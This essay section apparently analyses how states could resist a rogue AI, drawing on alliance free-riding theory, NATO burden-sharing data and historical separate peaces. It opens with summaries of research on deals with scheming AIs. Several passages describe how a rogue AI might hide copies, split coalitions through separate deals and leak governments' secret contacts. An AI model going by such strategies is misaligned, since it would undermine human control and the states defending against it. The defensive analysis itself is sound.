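Most recent work on credible agreements with AI concerns systems that people still control. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes deals with a misaligned AI that hides its aims but has less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. The developer would pay the AI to help, for example by revealing its misalignment or no longer sabotaging safety research. The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests, and most of it would stay in escrow until people could judge whether the AI had cooperated.

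The proposal draws on Fearon and applies the commitment problem to both sides. The AI may doubt that humans will pay, and humans may be unable to check what the AI is doing. Redwood Research is tentatively optimistic, partly because the payment would give the AI a stake in a future that humans control. But it warns that a powerful AI may ignore such an offer and try to take over. Its optimism is therefore a poor guide to a rogue AI, which would have much less to gain from human success.

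The order in which the parties deliver would also be different. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) discusses schemes in which AIs work safely for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and are compensated later if people can verify that they complied. In these schemes, the weaker, less trusted party delivers first. A state that builds server farms for a rogue AI in return for future protection would be delivering first to a party that is growing stronger, the arrangement the worked example warns against.

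Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), which its publisher describes as a rough research note, suggests that honest communication by companies could allow trade with AI systems instead of conflict. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that this is difficult at present because humans control so much of what an AI sees and remembers that it has trouble knowing whether an offer is real. A rogue AI might escape this problem, but if it could interfere with governments' communications, they might have similar trouble knowing whether an offer is real. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that, even for weaker systems, experts disagree about what a deal would look like and whether it is worth considering.

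A rogue AI would also have reason to distrust governments. A state that settled under threat might rejoin the resistance as soon as the odds improved, or reveal where the AI's servers are. If the AI expects this, it may break the deal first, even if it would rather keep it.

Fearon mentions that a rising state can ease this kind of commitment problem by giving up or limiting some of its new strength, so that others have less reason to attack. He thinks the old European practice of "compensation", in which powers that gained territory were expected to let others gain as well, partly served this purpose. A rogue AI could let states guard the server farms it depends on, so that they could still hurt it next year. In the worked example, this arrangement would have to keep the states' chance of winning at 37.5% or more. But Goldstein observes that an agreement about an off-switch is itself an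 agreement about power, which makes compromise unusually difficult. The states would also have to be sure the AI was not running anywhere else, since a single hidden copy could make their guards useless.

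## Free-riding in alliances

A state can also weaken the resistance without making a deal with the AI. It can free-ride, enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. It might stay in the coalition and argue for holding firm but leave the burden to its partners, since it will be as safe as they are if they win. The classic account of free-riding in alliances is Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They wanted to explain why the larger members of NATO, the alliance of North American and European countries, spent larger shares of their incomes on defence than the smaller ones, although the European members were closer to the front line. They looked for reasons in each country's own interests, while some people credited American moral superiority.

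### Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis

Their model has two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, and each ally's forces protect both equally. The figures here are invented. A unit of defence costs either country 6. When the two have X units between them, another unit is worth 20 − X to Big and half as much, 10 − X/2, to Little.

On its own, Big would buy defence until another unit was worth only what it cost, which happens at 14 units, where 20 − X = 6. Little would stop at 8, where 10 − X/2 = 6. If the two became allies and kept these forces, they would have 22 units, more than either thinks worth paying for, so both would cut. Little has no reason to buy any defence as long as Big provides at least 8 units, so it cuts to zero. Big stops cutting at 14, and neither then wants to change.

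The total of 14 units is too low for the two countries together. One more unit would be worth 6 to Big and 3 to Little, or 9 in all, and would cost only 6. They would gain by going on to 16 units, but Big counts only its own benefit and stops at 14. Big also pays the whole cost although it gets only two-thirds of the benefit.

Real allies seldom contribute nothing. A country with free protection has money left over and may spend some of it on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser show that the larger ally would still carry a disproportionate share of the burden. If Big is twice Little's size and provides twice as much defence, another unit is still worth twice as much to Big but costs both countries the same. Either Big will want more or Little will want less.

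They recommend sharing the cost of additional units. Suppose Big keeps paying for its 14 units, and the two split the cost of any more in proportion to their benefits, so that Big pays 4 per unit and Little pays 2. Both then want 16 units. For the two extra units, Big pays 8 and gains 10, and Little pays 4 and gains 5. Little would refuse to split the cost of all 16 units this way, because it would pay 32 and gain only 5 more than it already gets free. A coalition against a rogue AI would therefore find it easier to agree on shares of new efforts than to redistribute the cost of what its strongest member already does.

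### NATO in 1964

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on NATO's members, leaving out Iceland.

| Member | National product, 1964 (billions of dollars) | Defence budget as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.0 | 9.0% |
| West Germany | 88.9 | 5.5% |
| United Kingdom | 79.5 | 7.0% |
| France | 73.4 | 6.7% |
| Italy | 43.6 | 4.1% |
| Canada | 38.1 | 4.4% |
| Netherlands | 15.0 | 4.9% |
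| Belgium | 13.4 | 3.7% |
| Denmark | 7.7 | 3.3% |
| Turkey | 6.7 | 5.8% |
| Norway | 5.6 | 3.9% |
| Greece | 4.3 | 4.2% |
| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7% |

The United States had about 60% of the members' combined product and paid about 71% of their combined defence budgets. The rank correlation between a member's size and the share of its product that it spent on defence was 0.49, which was statistically significant. But the result depends a good deal on which countries are in the sample. Without the United States, the correlation is 0.36, too low to be significant with thirteen countries. Without Portugal, it is 0.73. Portugal was the second-smallest economy in the table but had the second-highest share because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola, a war unrelated to NATO.

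Stronger evidence came from NATO's pipelines, supply depots and other common facilities. Members paid for these according to negotiated percentages, so each paid part of the cost of every addition. In 1960 the United States had about 63% of the members' combined national income and 74% of their military budgets, but it paid only 37% of the cost of the common facilities. Smaller members tended to spend a larger share of their income on the facilities than larger members. This fits the theory, but the facilities were all in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host country, so the smaller members had other reasons to contribute.

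### Benefits an ally keeps for itself

Olson and Zeckhauser recognised that defence spending often brings a country benefits its allies do not share, as Portugal's war in Angola illustrates. Suppose Little's forces also guard its coast, and that if it already has y units of its own, another is worth an extra 5 − y to it. Little now buys 2 units and Big buys 12. The total stays at 14 because Big cuts its spending by as much as Little adds, but Little pays a seventh of the cost instead of nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser drew the odd conclusion that some suspicion between allies can help an alliance, because countries that distrust one another keep larger forces.

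Todd Sandler and several co-authors developed this into the joint product model, in which weapons provide both shared and private benefits. Deterrence protects every ally, but weapons that limit the damage to one country mainly help that country. The larger the private part, the less an ally can leave to others. Plümper and Neumayer (2015) report in *Free-riding in alliances* that Sandler and Forbes found that the correlation between size and the share spent on defence fell from 0.32 in 1960 to 0.10 in 1975. Sandler and Forbes attributed the fall to NATO's shift in 1967 from relying on massive nuclear retaliation to "flexible response".

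Plümper and Neumayer doubt that the type of weapon matters so much. A well-protected country risks less by defending an ally, so protective weapons can make its promise to do so more believable. Plümper and Neumayer think free-riding depends mainly on how closely the allies' interests align. If the largest ally would defend the others out of self-interest, it can't credibly threaten to abandon them for spending too little.

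Governments would probably need little urging to protect their own power grids from a rogue AI, because most of the benefit would stay at home. They would be slower to pay for finding copies of the AI in other countries. If they all expected the AI to threaten them next, their interests would align closely, which would make free-riding worse. A strong state that had to defeat the AI for its own safety could not credibly threaten to withhold protection from a neighbour that had done nothing.

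### Weakest links and best shots

In the Atlantis example, the allies' efforts add together. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods work differently. The member that contributes least sets the level of a weakest-link good, and the member that contributes most sets the level of a best-shot good.

Denying a rogue AI refuge may be a weakest-link good. If the AI can move its copies to the country that monitors data centres least closely, careful monitoring everywhere else does little. A method of finding and disabling the copies might be a best-shot good. Every state could use it once one state had developed it, and several half-finished methods would work no better than the best of them.

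With the same costs and benefits as before, Big and Little would do the following:

| How the efforts combine | Big provides | Little provides | Level reached | Best level for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They add up | 14 | 0 | 14 | 16 |
| Only the lowest counts | 8 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Only the highest counts | 14 | 0 | 14 | 16 |

Little cannot free-ride on a weakest-link good, because contributing less reduces the amount it receives. Big wants a level of 14, but Little stops at 8, so anything Big contributes beyond 8 is wasted. The shortfall is larger than in the other cases, although neither country is free-riding.

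Big can solve this by paying Little. Raising the level from 8 to 12 would cost each country 24. It would be worth 40 to Big but only 20 to Little, so Little would lose 4 by agreeing. If Big paid Little more than 4 but less than 16, both would be better off. A strong state that wanted to deny the AI refuge would therefore do better to pay for inspectors and equipment in careless countries than to keep improving its own, at least once its own were as good as those countries'.

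Trust matters here too, because if Big expects Little to provide only 5, Big will also provide 5, and Little will then have no reason to do more. Any level up to 8 can persist in this way, so the problem is an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg studied a weakest-link good when each participant knows only its own costs. They found that several outcomes were still possible and that even the best was inefficient.

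Olson and Zeckhauser noted that alliances usually want to grow, because a new member can add to the common defence without taking much from the others. Denying a rogue AI refuge is different because it is a weakest-link good. It depends on every country where the AI could run, whether or not that country has joined the coalition. A separate deal between the AI and the least careful of these countries could undo everyone else's work.

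This probably overstates the power of the weakest state, because a country with few data centres would make a poor refuge. The case may be closer to what economists call a weaker-link good, where the lowest contribution matters most but the others still count. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that, for such goods, suitable institutions can produce better outcomes than countries would reach acting separately, and that countries will keep to the arrangements without enforcement.

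A best-shot good has the opposite problem. Little contributes nothing, which is efficient because a second, smaller effort would be useless. The problem arises with two strong states. Suppose both have Big's costs and benefits, and either could develop the countermeasure at a cost of 84, giving each state a benefit of 182. A state that develops it gets 98, a state that lets the other do it gets 182, and if neither does, both get nothing. Each will wait if it thinks the other is more than about 54% likely to go ahead. If they cannot coordinate, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to go ahead with a probability of 54%, which leaves a 21% chance that neither does.

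Two rival states could avoid duplicating work on a countermeasure by agreeing which of them will do it and having the other pay part of the cost. But neither may want to give the other the lead in such a powerful technology, and each might prefer to build its own despite the expense. Duplication wastes money, but that would matter less than having no countermeasure at all.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these ideas with players who chose one after another. Theory predicted the least free-riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods, and the experiments strongly confirmed it. The test was partly meant to help explain why people free-ride far less than the traditional theory predicts. One reason may be that some real public goods depend on the lowest contribution, so people gain nothing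 by leaving the work to others.

### Tests on real alliances

Plümper and Neumayer object to the 1964 test because large countries have interests that small ones lack. The United States had troops and bases around the world, so it would have spent a larger share of its income on defence than Denmark even without NATO. They therefore looked at changes in spending rather than levels. For twelve of NATO's smaller members between 1956 and 1988, they estimated how strongly each country's military spending responded to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending in years when Soviet spending grew faster. They called a country a free-rider if the two responses added up to less than 1. A country would score 1 if it fully matched every American increase, or if it did not respond to American spending but fully matched Soviet increases in the years when Soviet spending grew faster.

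Only Portugal passed, with a total of about 1.1. West Germany scored 0.6, Norway 0.5 and Denmark 0.4, while Italy and Greece scored below 0.2 and the rest about zero or less. West Germany also passed in one alternative version of the test, which left out the Vietnam War years, so Plümper and Neumayer treat its case as inconclusive. The size of a country's economy had almost no correlation with its degree of free-riding. Location seemed to matter more, as countries that bordered the Soviet bloc, or lay within 150 miles of it by sea, free-rode less (a correlation of −0.72 among the eleven countries other than Portugal).

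Britain scored lowest on this measure, at about −0.4, although it spent 7% of its national product on defence in 1964, more than any other member except the United States and Portugal. A country whose spending starts high and gradually falls scores worse than one whose spending starts low and rises. Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge that this may make their ranking misleading. The finding about location is more useful, and it makes sense because a country near the enemy has more to lose if its allies arrive late.

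Other researchers define a free-rider as a country that cuts its spending when its allies raise theirs. *Demand for military spending in NATO, 1968–2015* (George and Sandler, 2018) found that such free-riding was prevalent. Their later paper, *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels* (2024), which covers 1991 to 2022, found it greatest in spending on equipment, followed by operations and maintenance, and then personnel. That order seems natural because soldiers' wages go to a country's own voters, while an ally's aircraft can protect a country that has none.

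Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, estimated the size of the effect using data on 27 members up to 2021, allowing for how slowly military budgets change. They found that if all the other allies permanently raise their spending by 1%, a typical member cuts its own by about 0.016% in the same year and by a cumulative 0.21% to 0.31% over fifteen years. They present this as larger than earlier work implied, because earlier models counted only the immediate effect.

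This free-riding is still far smaller than the simplest theory predicts. Under that theory, a country that provides 2% of an alliance's spending would cut its budget by about half to cancel out a 1% increase by everyone else. In practice, most of an ally's extra effort remains in place.

NATO may also be unusual. Josh Alley tested the claim about small members on 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 (PoliSciData, *Free-Riding in Alliances?*). Statecraft Lab (2021), where he worked, reports that he found free-riding based on economic weight was unusual. It suggests that the security an alliance provides may be only partly a public good, or that members bargain over their contributions. *The Triple Entente and the Triple Alliance 1880-1914* (1990) looked at the two alliances that later fought the First World War. Their members mostly responded to an ally's military effort by doing more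 themselves, although there were several cases of free-riding.

The evidence therefore supports the theory's main point, that allies do less than they would if they took one another's benefits into account, better than its prediction that the smallest do least. In a coalition against an AI, a small country that feels directly threatened may do more than its size suggests, while a large one that feels safe may do less.

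### NATO's spending since 2014

NATO's members agreed in 2014 to move towards spending 2% of GDP on defence within a decade. Only three members met the target that year. NATO estimated in August 2025 that every member with armed forces would meet it that year, although the United States still accounted for about three-fifths of the alliance's defence spending. At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, the members set a target of 5% by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related spending, such as infrastructure and the protection of networks.

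The threat from Russia is the most obvious explanation for the rise. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Sandler, in *NATO*, wrote that the invasion had united the alliance more than anything else since 1991, with countries such as Germany promising huge spending increases. Lanoszka, in *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, had already pointed to members in Central and Eastern Europe that were arming against Russia. This explanation also best fits the differences between members. In the 2025 estimates, Poland spent over 4% of its national product, and all three Baltic states spent a larger share than the United States. The Baltic states are among NATO's smallest economies, so their spending strongly contradicts the old prediction about size but supports Plümper and Neumayer's finding about location.

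The effect of American pressure is harder to separate from that of the threat, because both grew over the same years. Donald Trump called NATO obsolete during his 2016 campaign and then made low European spending his main complaint against the allies. *A tale of five stories* describes how, after years of cuts, all the European members and Canada were investing significantly more. But the United States had complained for decades without much effect, and Olson and Zeckhauser had predicted that such appeals would fail because small contributions reflected national interests. Pressure probably affected the size of the targets more than the wish to spend. In the 2025 estimates, several members far from Russia, including Spain, Belgium and Portugal, spent almost exactly 2% of GDP. This suggests they were trying to satisfy an ally, since a country responding to a threat would have no particular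 reason to stop there.

Domestic politics mostly favored lower defense spending. An Atlantic Council article points out that the eurozone's economy shrank by 6.2% in 2020, that growth fell from 5.2% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and that rising interest rates made borrowing harder. Many governments spent more anyway, which the article takes as evidence against the charge of free-riding. The increases are evidence that national budgets can change when voters are frightened enough, but one increase cannot show whether a country is still leaving part of the cost to the United States.

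Low European spending may also have suited the United States. Lanoszka argues that the European allies agreed during the Cold War not to acquire nuclear weapons as part of a bargain with the United States, so what looks like free-riding today may result from that agreement. *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, a book review in The National Interest, calls the unequal burden a "conscious choice" by the United States, which can keep more influence over weaker allies. A state leading a coalition against an AI might also prefer weaker allies it can influence to equal partners, and it would then have less reason to complain when they contributed little.

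### Budgets and battles

All this evidence about NATO concerns peacetime budgets. Olson and Zeckhauser expected countries to behave differently in all-out war or extreme danger, when they may spend everything they save through an ally's help on more defence. They cite Britain, whose war effort did not fall between 1941 and 1944 even though American mobilisation gave it far more allied strength to rely on. If threatened states believed that a rogue AI might destroy them, they might keep up their own efforts as Britain did, rather than free-ride as Belgium did in 1964.

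Evidence from smaller wars is less encouraging. *The likelihood of local allies free-riding* (Elias, 2017) examined 144 requests that the United States made to its local allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The allies were likely to free-ride in 45% of cases, and did so more often when the United States could not exclude them from the benefits. These governments were fighting for survival, but they had a far richer partner with its own reasons to keep fighting. A weak state threatened by an AI might be in the same position if it thought that a great power would fight regardless.

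*Brothers in Arms* (2010) reports more encouraging results from laboratory experiments. Players allied against an outside enemy free-rode far less than theory predicts, even though they could not talk to one another and did not expect to meet again. Knowing that they might later have to fight each other over the winnings did not discourage them. But this solidarity could disappear quickly once the enemy was gone, so a coalition might find it harder to keep watching for hidden copies of the AI after the AI's main defeat.

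Peacetime NATO is in one respect an easier case than resistance to a rogue AI. A member that raised its defense budget lost money, but the Soviet Union did not attack it in response. An AI that could harm each state separately might punish the largest contributors first, which would give even states that valued the common effort a reason to contribute quietly or not at all. States could reduce this risk by contributing in ways the AI could not easily trace to one country, such as paying into a common fund, but the other members would also find these contributions harder to check, which makes free-riding easier.

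## Separate peaces in wartime coalitions

A free-rider at least stays in the coalition, but a member that makes a separate peace leaves its partners to fight on without it. The enemy can then send the forces it had used against that member to fight the others. Governments have often tried to prevent this by promising one another not to make peace separately. Some kept the promise until the war ended, while others broke it within three months.

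Suppose a member of a coalition values victory at 100 and defeat at nothing. It puts the chance of victory at 50% and expects the rest of the war to cost it 20, so fighting on is worth 30. The enemy offers it a separate peace worth 25, and it stays. Any one of several small changes would make it leave:

| What changes | Value of fighting on | Value of leaving now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 25 |
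| The rest of the war will cost 26 | 24 | 25 |
| The chance of victory falls to 44% | 24 | 25 |
| The enemy improves its offer | 30 | 31 |
| The partner is 25% likely to leave first | 23.75 | 25 |

The last row assumes that the enemy will offer the member only 5 once its partner has left. The member would have to accept, because fighting alone with a 10% chance of victory is worth −10. If r is the chance that the partner leaves first, fighting on is worth 30 − 25r, which is less than the 25 from leaving when r is more than one fifth. A member that would prefer to fight on with its partner would therefore do better to leave even if it were 79% sure that the partner would stay.

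Losses already suffered do not count directly in a member's choice between fighting on and making peace, since no peace can undo them, but they help predict future losses and leave the member with fewer troops. In practice, the motives for a separate peace usually occur together. A lost battle raises the expected losses from continuing, lowers the chance of victory and makes each partner wonder what the other is planning.

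### Russia leaves the First World War

On 5 September 1914, a month after the war began, Britain, France and Russia promised one another not to make peace separately or propose peace terms without first consulting the others. Russia kept this promise for three years. The Provisional Government that replaced the tsar in March 1917 renewed it and attacked that summer, but the offensive collapsed within weeks and many soldiers deserted.

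The Bolsheviks, who seized power on 7 November 1917, had campaigned against the war and did not feel bound by the tsar's treaties. They immediately called on all the warring countries to make peace without annexations or indemnities, but the Allies ignored them. George Buchanan, the British ambassador, advised London to release Russia from its promise not to make a separate peace, because he feared that holding an exhausted people to it would turn them against Britain. The Allied leaders, meeting in Paris, refused. On 15 December Russia signed an armistice with Germany and its allies at Brest-Litovsk.

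The Bolsheviks then argued for two months about the peace terms, which would take Poland, Lithuania and part of Latvia from Russia. Lenin wanted to accept because, he said, the army could not fight, the new state needed a breathing space, and a revolution in Germany might soon undo the terms. Nikolai Bukharin wanted a revolutionary war because he thought a bargain with the German empire would betray workers elsewhere. Leon Trotsky, who led the negotiations, proposed to stop fighting without signing anything, hoping German soldiers would refuse to attack a country that had declared the war over. When Lenin consulted 63 leading party members in January, 32 supported revolutionary war, 16 supported Trotsky and 15 supported peace.

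Trotsky tried his plan on 10 February 1918. The Germans attacked eight days later and advanced more than a hundred miles within a week against almost no resistance. They then sent harsher terms and allowed 48 hours for a reply. Lenin threatened to resign, and the party's Central Committee accepted the terms by seven votes to four, with Trotsky and three others abstaining.

Under the treaty of 3 March 1918, Russia gave up Poland, Lithuania and Courland (western Latvia), let German police occupy the rest of Latvia and Estonia, and recognised an independent Ukraine, which had already made its own peace with Germany. It also agreed to withdraw from Finland and to evacuate three districts in the Caucasus that the Ottoman Empire wanted. It lost roughly a third of the old empire's population and farmland and most of its coal. A supplementary agreement in August required Russia to pay six billion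 marks. The Soviet government annulled the treaty on 13 November, two days after Germany's armistice with the western Allies.

Lenin's gamble succeeded, though largely because the partners he had abandoned kept fighting. Russia was much like the state in the ten-state example that settles for a year and still benefits if the others win. But leaving the war also hurt Russia. Allied troops landed in Russian ports during 1918, partly to keep supplies from the Germans and later to help the Bolsheviks' enemies in the civil war. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states also stayed independent after Germany's defeat.

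Russia's exit quickly hurt its partners. Romania had relied on the Russian army to hold its front, so it signed an armistice in December 1917 and a peace treaty the following May. It rejoined the war the day before the armistice in the west. Germany moved more than forty divisions to the western front and attacked there on 21 March 1918. But German leaders, whose political survival seemed to require a large victory, had taken so much land in the east that they left about a million soldiers there to hold it. A milder treaty with Russia would probably have freed more of them to fight in the west.

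The treaty also affected governments that had not signed it. In April 1918 President Wilson cited Germany's actions in Russia as the reason for answering it with force alone. The treaty damaged Germany's reputation, and a rogue AI might want to avoid similar damage, but Germany seems to have valued the territory more.

### France in June 1940

The joint declaration that Britain and France issued on 28 March 1940 was stricter than the one of 1914, but it lasted less than twelve weeks. It ruled out a separate armistice as well as a separate peace, and neither government could open negotiations without the other's consent.

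Germany attacked on 10 May 1940 and reached the Channel ten days later. By 4 June Britain had evacuated its army from Dunkirk, along with more than a hundred thousand French soldiers, and on 14 June the Germans entered Paris. General Weygand, the French commander, and Marshal Pétain, the deputy prime minister, wanted a separate armistice. France had lost most of its best divisions, and both men expected Britain to fall soon. They also resented Britain's decision to keep most of its fighter aircraft at home, and suspected that it was already looking after itself.

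Prime Minister Reynaud preferred to have the army in France lay down its arms while the government went to North Africa with the fleet and continued the war from there. The Dutch had done something similar a month earlier, when their army surrendered and their queen and ministers carried on from London. Weygand refused because he thought it dishonourable for soldiers to surrender while politicians fought on. The choice mattered a great deal to Britain because France's navy and colonies would remain in the war if only the army surrendered, but an armistice between governments would take them out of it.

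On 16 June the British government agreed that France could ask for Germany's terms, provided that the French fleet sailed to British ports at once. It then withdrew this reply and proposed that the two countries merge into a Franco-British Union. The French cabinet was not interested, since many ministers expected Britain to lose. Reynaud resigned that evening, and Pétain formed a government and asked for terms during the night. His request broke the declaration, because Britain had offered only a conditional release and France had not met the condition. Pétain's supporters replied that Britain had no right to complain because it had sent too few troops and aircraft.

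The armistice of 22 June 1940 put about three-fifths of France under German occupation, including Paris and the Atlantic coast. France had to pay for the occupation, reduce its army at home to 100,000 men and hand over German refugees on demand. Germany kept more than a million and a half French prisoners of war. But Hitler left France its colonies and a government of its own, and he asked it to disarm its fleet rather than surrender it. He feared that under harsher terms the government would move to North Africa and take the fleet with it. France therefore got better terms than it would have without a fleet and colonies to withdraw from the war. Pétain's government, based at Vichy, later collaborated with Germany, which occupied the rest of the country in November 1942.

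Hitler's promise not to use the French fleet satisfied France but not Britain. On 3 July 1940 British ships attacked French warships at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria and killed almost 1,300 sailors who had been allies a fortnight before. France had said that it would never hand the ships over, and it kept its word in November 1942, when French crews sank most of the remaining fleet at Toulon to keep it from the Germans. But Britain faced invasion in 1940 and could not safely rely on the French promise.

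A state with large data centres or powerful weapons might meet the same reaction if it settled with a rogue AI. Its former partners could not be sure that the AI would stay out of those facilities, so they might attack them. Such attacks would penalise leaving the coalition without requiring members to deposit anything in advance, but they might also kill people who mean no harm.

The British reply of 16 June suggests a better arrangement, in which a coalition agrees beforehand on what a departing member must do first, such as disable certain weapons or let its partners remove equipment. A government that cannot continue could then leave without breaking its word. But a recognised way out might make leaving too easy, so the conditions would have to be demanding enough to deter members that were merely tempted. They would also have to be possible to meet quickly, because a government in France's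 position that June might have only a few days to act, with its cabinet moving from town to town.

Britain did not follow France into an armistice in 1940. Its War Cabinet had discussed in late May whether to approach Italy about possible terms, but Churchill persuaded his colleagues to fight on. The Channel, the navy and the hope of American help gave Britain much better prospects alone than France had, so fighting remained better than settling even after France left. One departure leads to others mainly when the remaining members need the one that left, as Romania needed Russia in 1917.

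### Prussia's eleven years of peace

Prussia and Austria had been fighting revolutionary France since 1792. By 1794 Prussia was short of money, and Britain and the Dutch Republic agreed to pay for about 62,000 Prussian soldiers. The soldiers did little fighting, because Prussia was also competing with Russia and Austria for what remained of Poland and wanted troops there. Britain stopped paying that autumn. The money had persuaded Prussia to sign the agreement, but Prussia still cared more about Poland than about fighting France.

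Prussia made peace with France at Basel on 5 April 1795. French troops would stay in the Prussian lands west of the Rhine until a general peace, and a secret article promised Prussia compensation east of the river if France kept them. An agreement in May made northern Germany neutral. Spain, which French armies had invaded, signed its own treaty at Basel in July. Austria and Britain continued the war.

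For a decade the peace looked like a success. Prussia took Warsaw in the final partition of Poland, and in 1803 it received German bishoprics that more than made up for its losses on the Rhine. Meanwhile France defeated Austria in 1797 and again in 1800. When Austria and Russia went to war with France in 1805, Prussia hesitated, and Napoleon beat the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz before Prussia joined them. He then made Prussia take Hanover, which belonged to the British king, and this brought Prussia into a war with Britain.

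In the summer of 1806, the Prussians learned that Napoleon had offered to give Hanover back to Britain. They went to war against France with Saxony as an ally, but Austria had already made peace and the Russian army was still far away. Napoleon destroyed their main forces at Jena and Auerstedt on 14 October and was in Berlin less than two weeks later. Prussia lost about half of its territory and people in the Treaty of Tilsit in 1807.

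Prussia's 1795 peace with France resembles the bargain with a growing adversary in Powell's model. France kept most of its side of the deal while it had other enemies, but by 1806 it had much less reason to. Still, Prussia may not have chosen badly in 1795. Its treasury was almost empty, its partners distrusted it, and the coalition might well have lost anyway. Prussia is easier to criticize for the years after Basel, when it let France beat its other opponents one at a time and did little to prepare for a war with France itself. A state that settles with a rogue AI to gain time would likewise need to use that time to prepare for a later conflict.

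### Members that could not leave freely

In the Pact of Steel of May 1939, Italy promised Germany that it would not make peace without German agreement, and it renewed the promise in December 1941. By the summer of 1943, it had lost its African empire and an army in Russia. The Allies landed in Sicily on 10 July, and on 25 July King Victor Emmanuel III dismissed Mussolini. The new prime minister, Marshal Badoglio, announced that Italy would keep fighting, then secretly sent an envoy to negotiate with the Allies. The Germans did not believe Badoglio's announcement and poured troops into Italy during August.

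The Italians feared the Germans, so they wanted the Allies to land in strength near Rome before Italy announced that it had changed sides. The Allies wanted the announcement first, and would not tell a government that was still formally their enemy where or when they would land. Italy signed the armistice in Sicily on 3 September, with an understanding that both sides would announce it just before the main landing. An American airborne division was ready to help defend Rome. But on 8 September an American general who had secretly entered the city found that the Italians could not secure the airfields, and Badoglio asked for a delay. Eisenhower, the Allied commander, cancelled the drop but still broadcast news of the armistice that evening, and Badoglio had to confirm it on the radio about an hour later.

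Badoglio's broadcast told Italian troops to stop fighting the Allies and to resist attacks from anyone else, but most units had no plan for resisting the Germans. The king and Badoglio fled Rome the next morning. Within days the Germans had disarmed most of the Italian army. They took more than 600,000 soldiers to camps, where tens of thousands died, and on the Greek island of Cephalonia they shot large numbers of Italians who had surrendered after resisting. The Germans occupied Rome, began deporting Italian Jews in the autumn, and put Mussolini in charge of a puppet state in the north. The front moved slowly up the peninsula until May 1945.

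Italy gained something from its separate peace. Roosevelt and Churchill had told its envoys that they would ease the terms according to how much Italy helped against Germany. Italy declared war on Germany in October 1943 and fought the rest of the war as a "co-belligerent", a partner without the status of an ally. After the war the victors did not divide Italy into occupation zones, as they did Germany. Under the peace treaty of 1947, Italy lost its colonies, the Dodecanese islands and most of Istria, and had to pay 360 million dollars in reparations. It is hard to say whether staying with Germany would have been worse, since the Allies would have invaded either way, but the political outcome for Italy was clearly better than Germany's.

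A government that had been hosting a rogue AI and wanted to change sides would be in much the same position as Italy in 1943, because the dangerous partner would already be inside the country and would notice preparations for leaving. New allies might not trust such a government with their plans. The Italian case suggests that they should worry less about being deceived and more about whether the government can carry out its part when the time comes. Hungary fared even worse than Italy, as Germany learned of its contacts with the Allies and occupied it in March 1944. Romania changed sides successfully that August, when a large Soviet army was entering the country.

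Emperor Karl of Austria-Hungary, who took the throne in November 1916, feared that the war would destroy his empire. He approached France through his brother-in-law, Prince Sixtus of Bourbon-Parma, an officer in the Belgian army. In a letter of 24 March 1917, he promised to support France's claim to Alsace-Lorraine, which his ally Germany held, and the restoration of Belgium. Historians disagree over whether he meant to leave the war without Germany or hoped to push Germany towards a general peace.

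The British prime minister, Lloyd George, liked the idea of a separate peace with Austria-Hungary. But Britain and France had promised Italy the South Tyrol and Trieste when it joined them in 1915, and Karl would not offer enough Austrian territory. In April 1917 the Italian foreign minister refused to accept less, and the talks failed. The promise that helped bring Italy into the Allied coalition had made it harder to split the opposing one. States that divide the expected gains of victory in advance may later have nothing left to offer a member of the enemy's camp, such as a government that wants to stop hosting the AI.

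The affair did its worst damage a year later, in April 1918, when Karl's foreign minister, Count Czernin, claimed in a speech that France had asked for peace talks. The French prime minister, Clemenceau, responded by publishing Karl's letter. Karl denied having written the damaging passage, and Czernin resigned. In May Karl travelled to German headquarters and agreed to closer military and economic ties, so his attempt to gain some independence from Germany left him more dependent on it.

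An AI that negotiated with many governments would have a record of every inquiry they made, including those that led nowhere. It could release these records at a time of its choosing to damage trust among the states, whether or not any of them intended to settle. A government might protect itself by telling its partners about any contact on the same day. The government could also claim that the record was forged, and people might believe this more readily of an AI than they did of Clemenceau.

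### A pledge that largely held

In early January 1942, 26 governments signed the Declaration by United Nations. Each promised to use its full resources against the Axis members with which it was at war, and not to make a separate armistice or peace. By the spring of 1945, 47 governments had signed. None of the leading powers left the coalition before the enemy it was fighting had surrendered.

Conditions were more favourable than in 1914 or 1940, whereas the wording was hardly stricter and so can't explain the difference. Germany had torn up its own non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union six months earlier, which made any new offer hard to believe. Several signatories were governments in exile that had already lost their countries and would recover them only through victory. American supplies also made it easier to keep fighting, and after the winter of 1942–43 most members expected to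 win. In the terms of the first table, the value of fighting on was high and rising, while the enemy could offer little of value.

The Allies also limited what they could negotiate with the enemy. In January 1943, at a conference in Casablanca, Roosevelt announced that they would accept only the unconditional surrender of Germany, Italy and Japan. Stalin was not there, and he was still waiting for his allies to invade France. The announcement was an assurance to him that they would not strike a bargain with Germany while his army did most of the fighting. It also made a breach easier to recognise, because partners who had ruled out discussing terms had fewer innocent reasons to meet the enemy in secret.

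The system came under strain in March 1945, when American officials in Switzerland met Karl Wolff, an SS general, to discuss the surrender of German forces in Italy. They kept Soviet officers out of the talks, and Stalin accused his allies of letting Germany move troops to fight the Soviets. Roosevelt angrily denied it. In May Hitler's successor, Admiral Dönitz, tried to surrender to the western Allies alone, but Eisenhower insisted that German forces surrender on every front at once.

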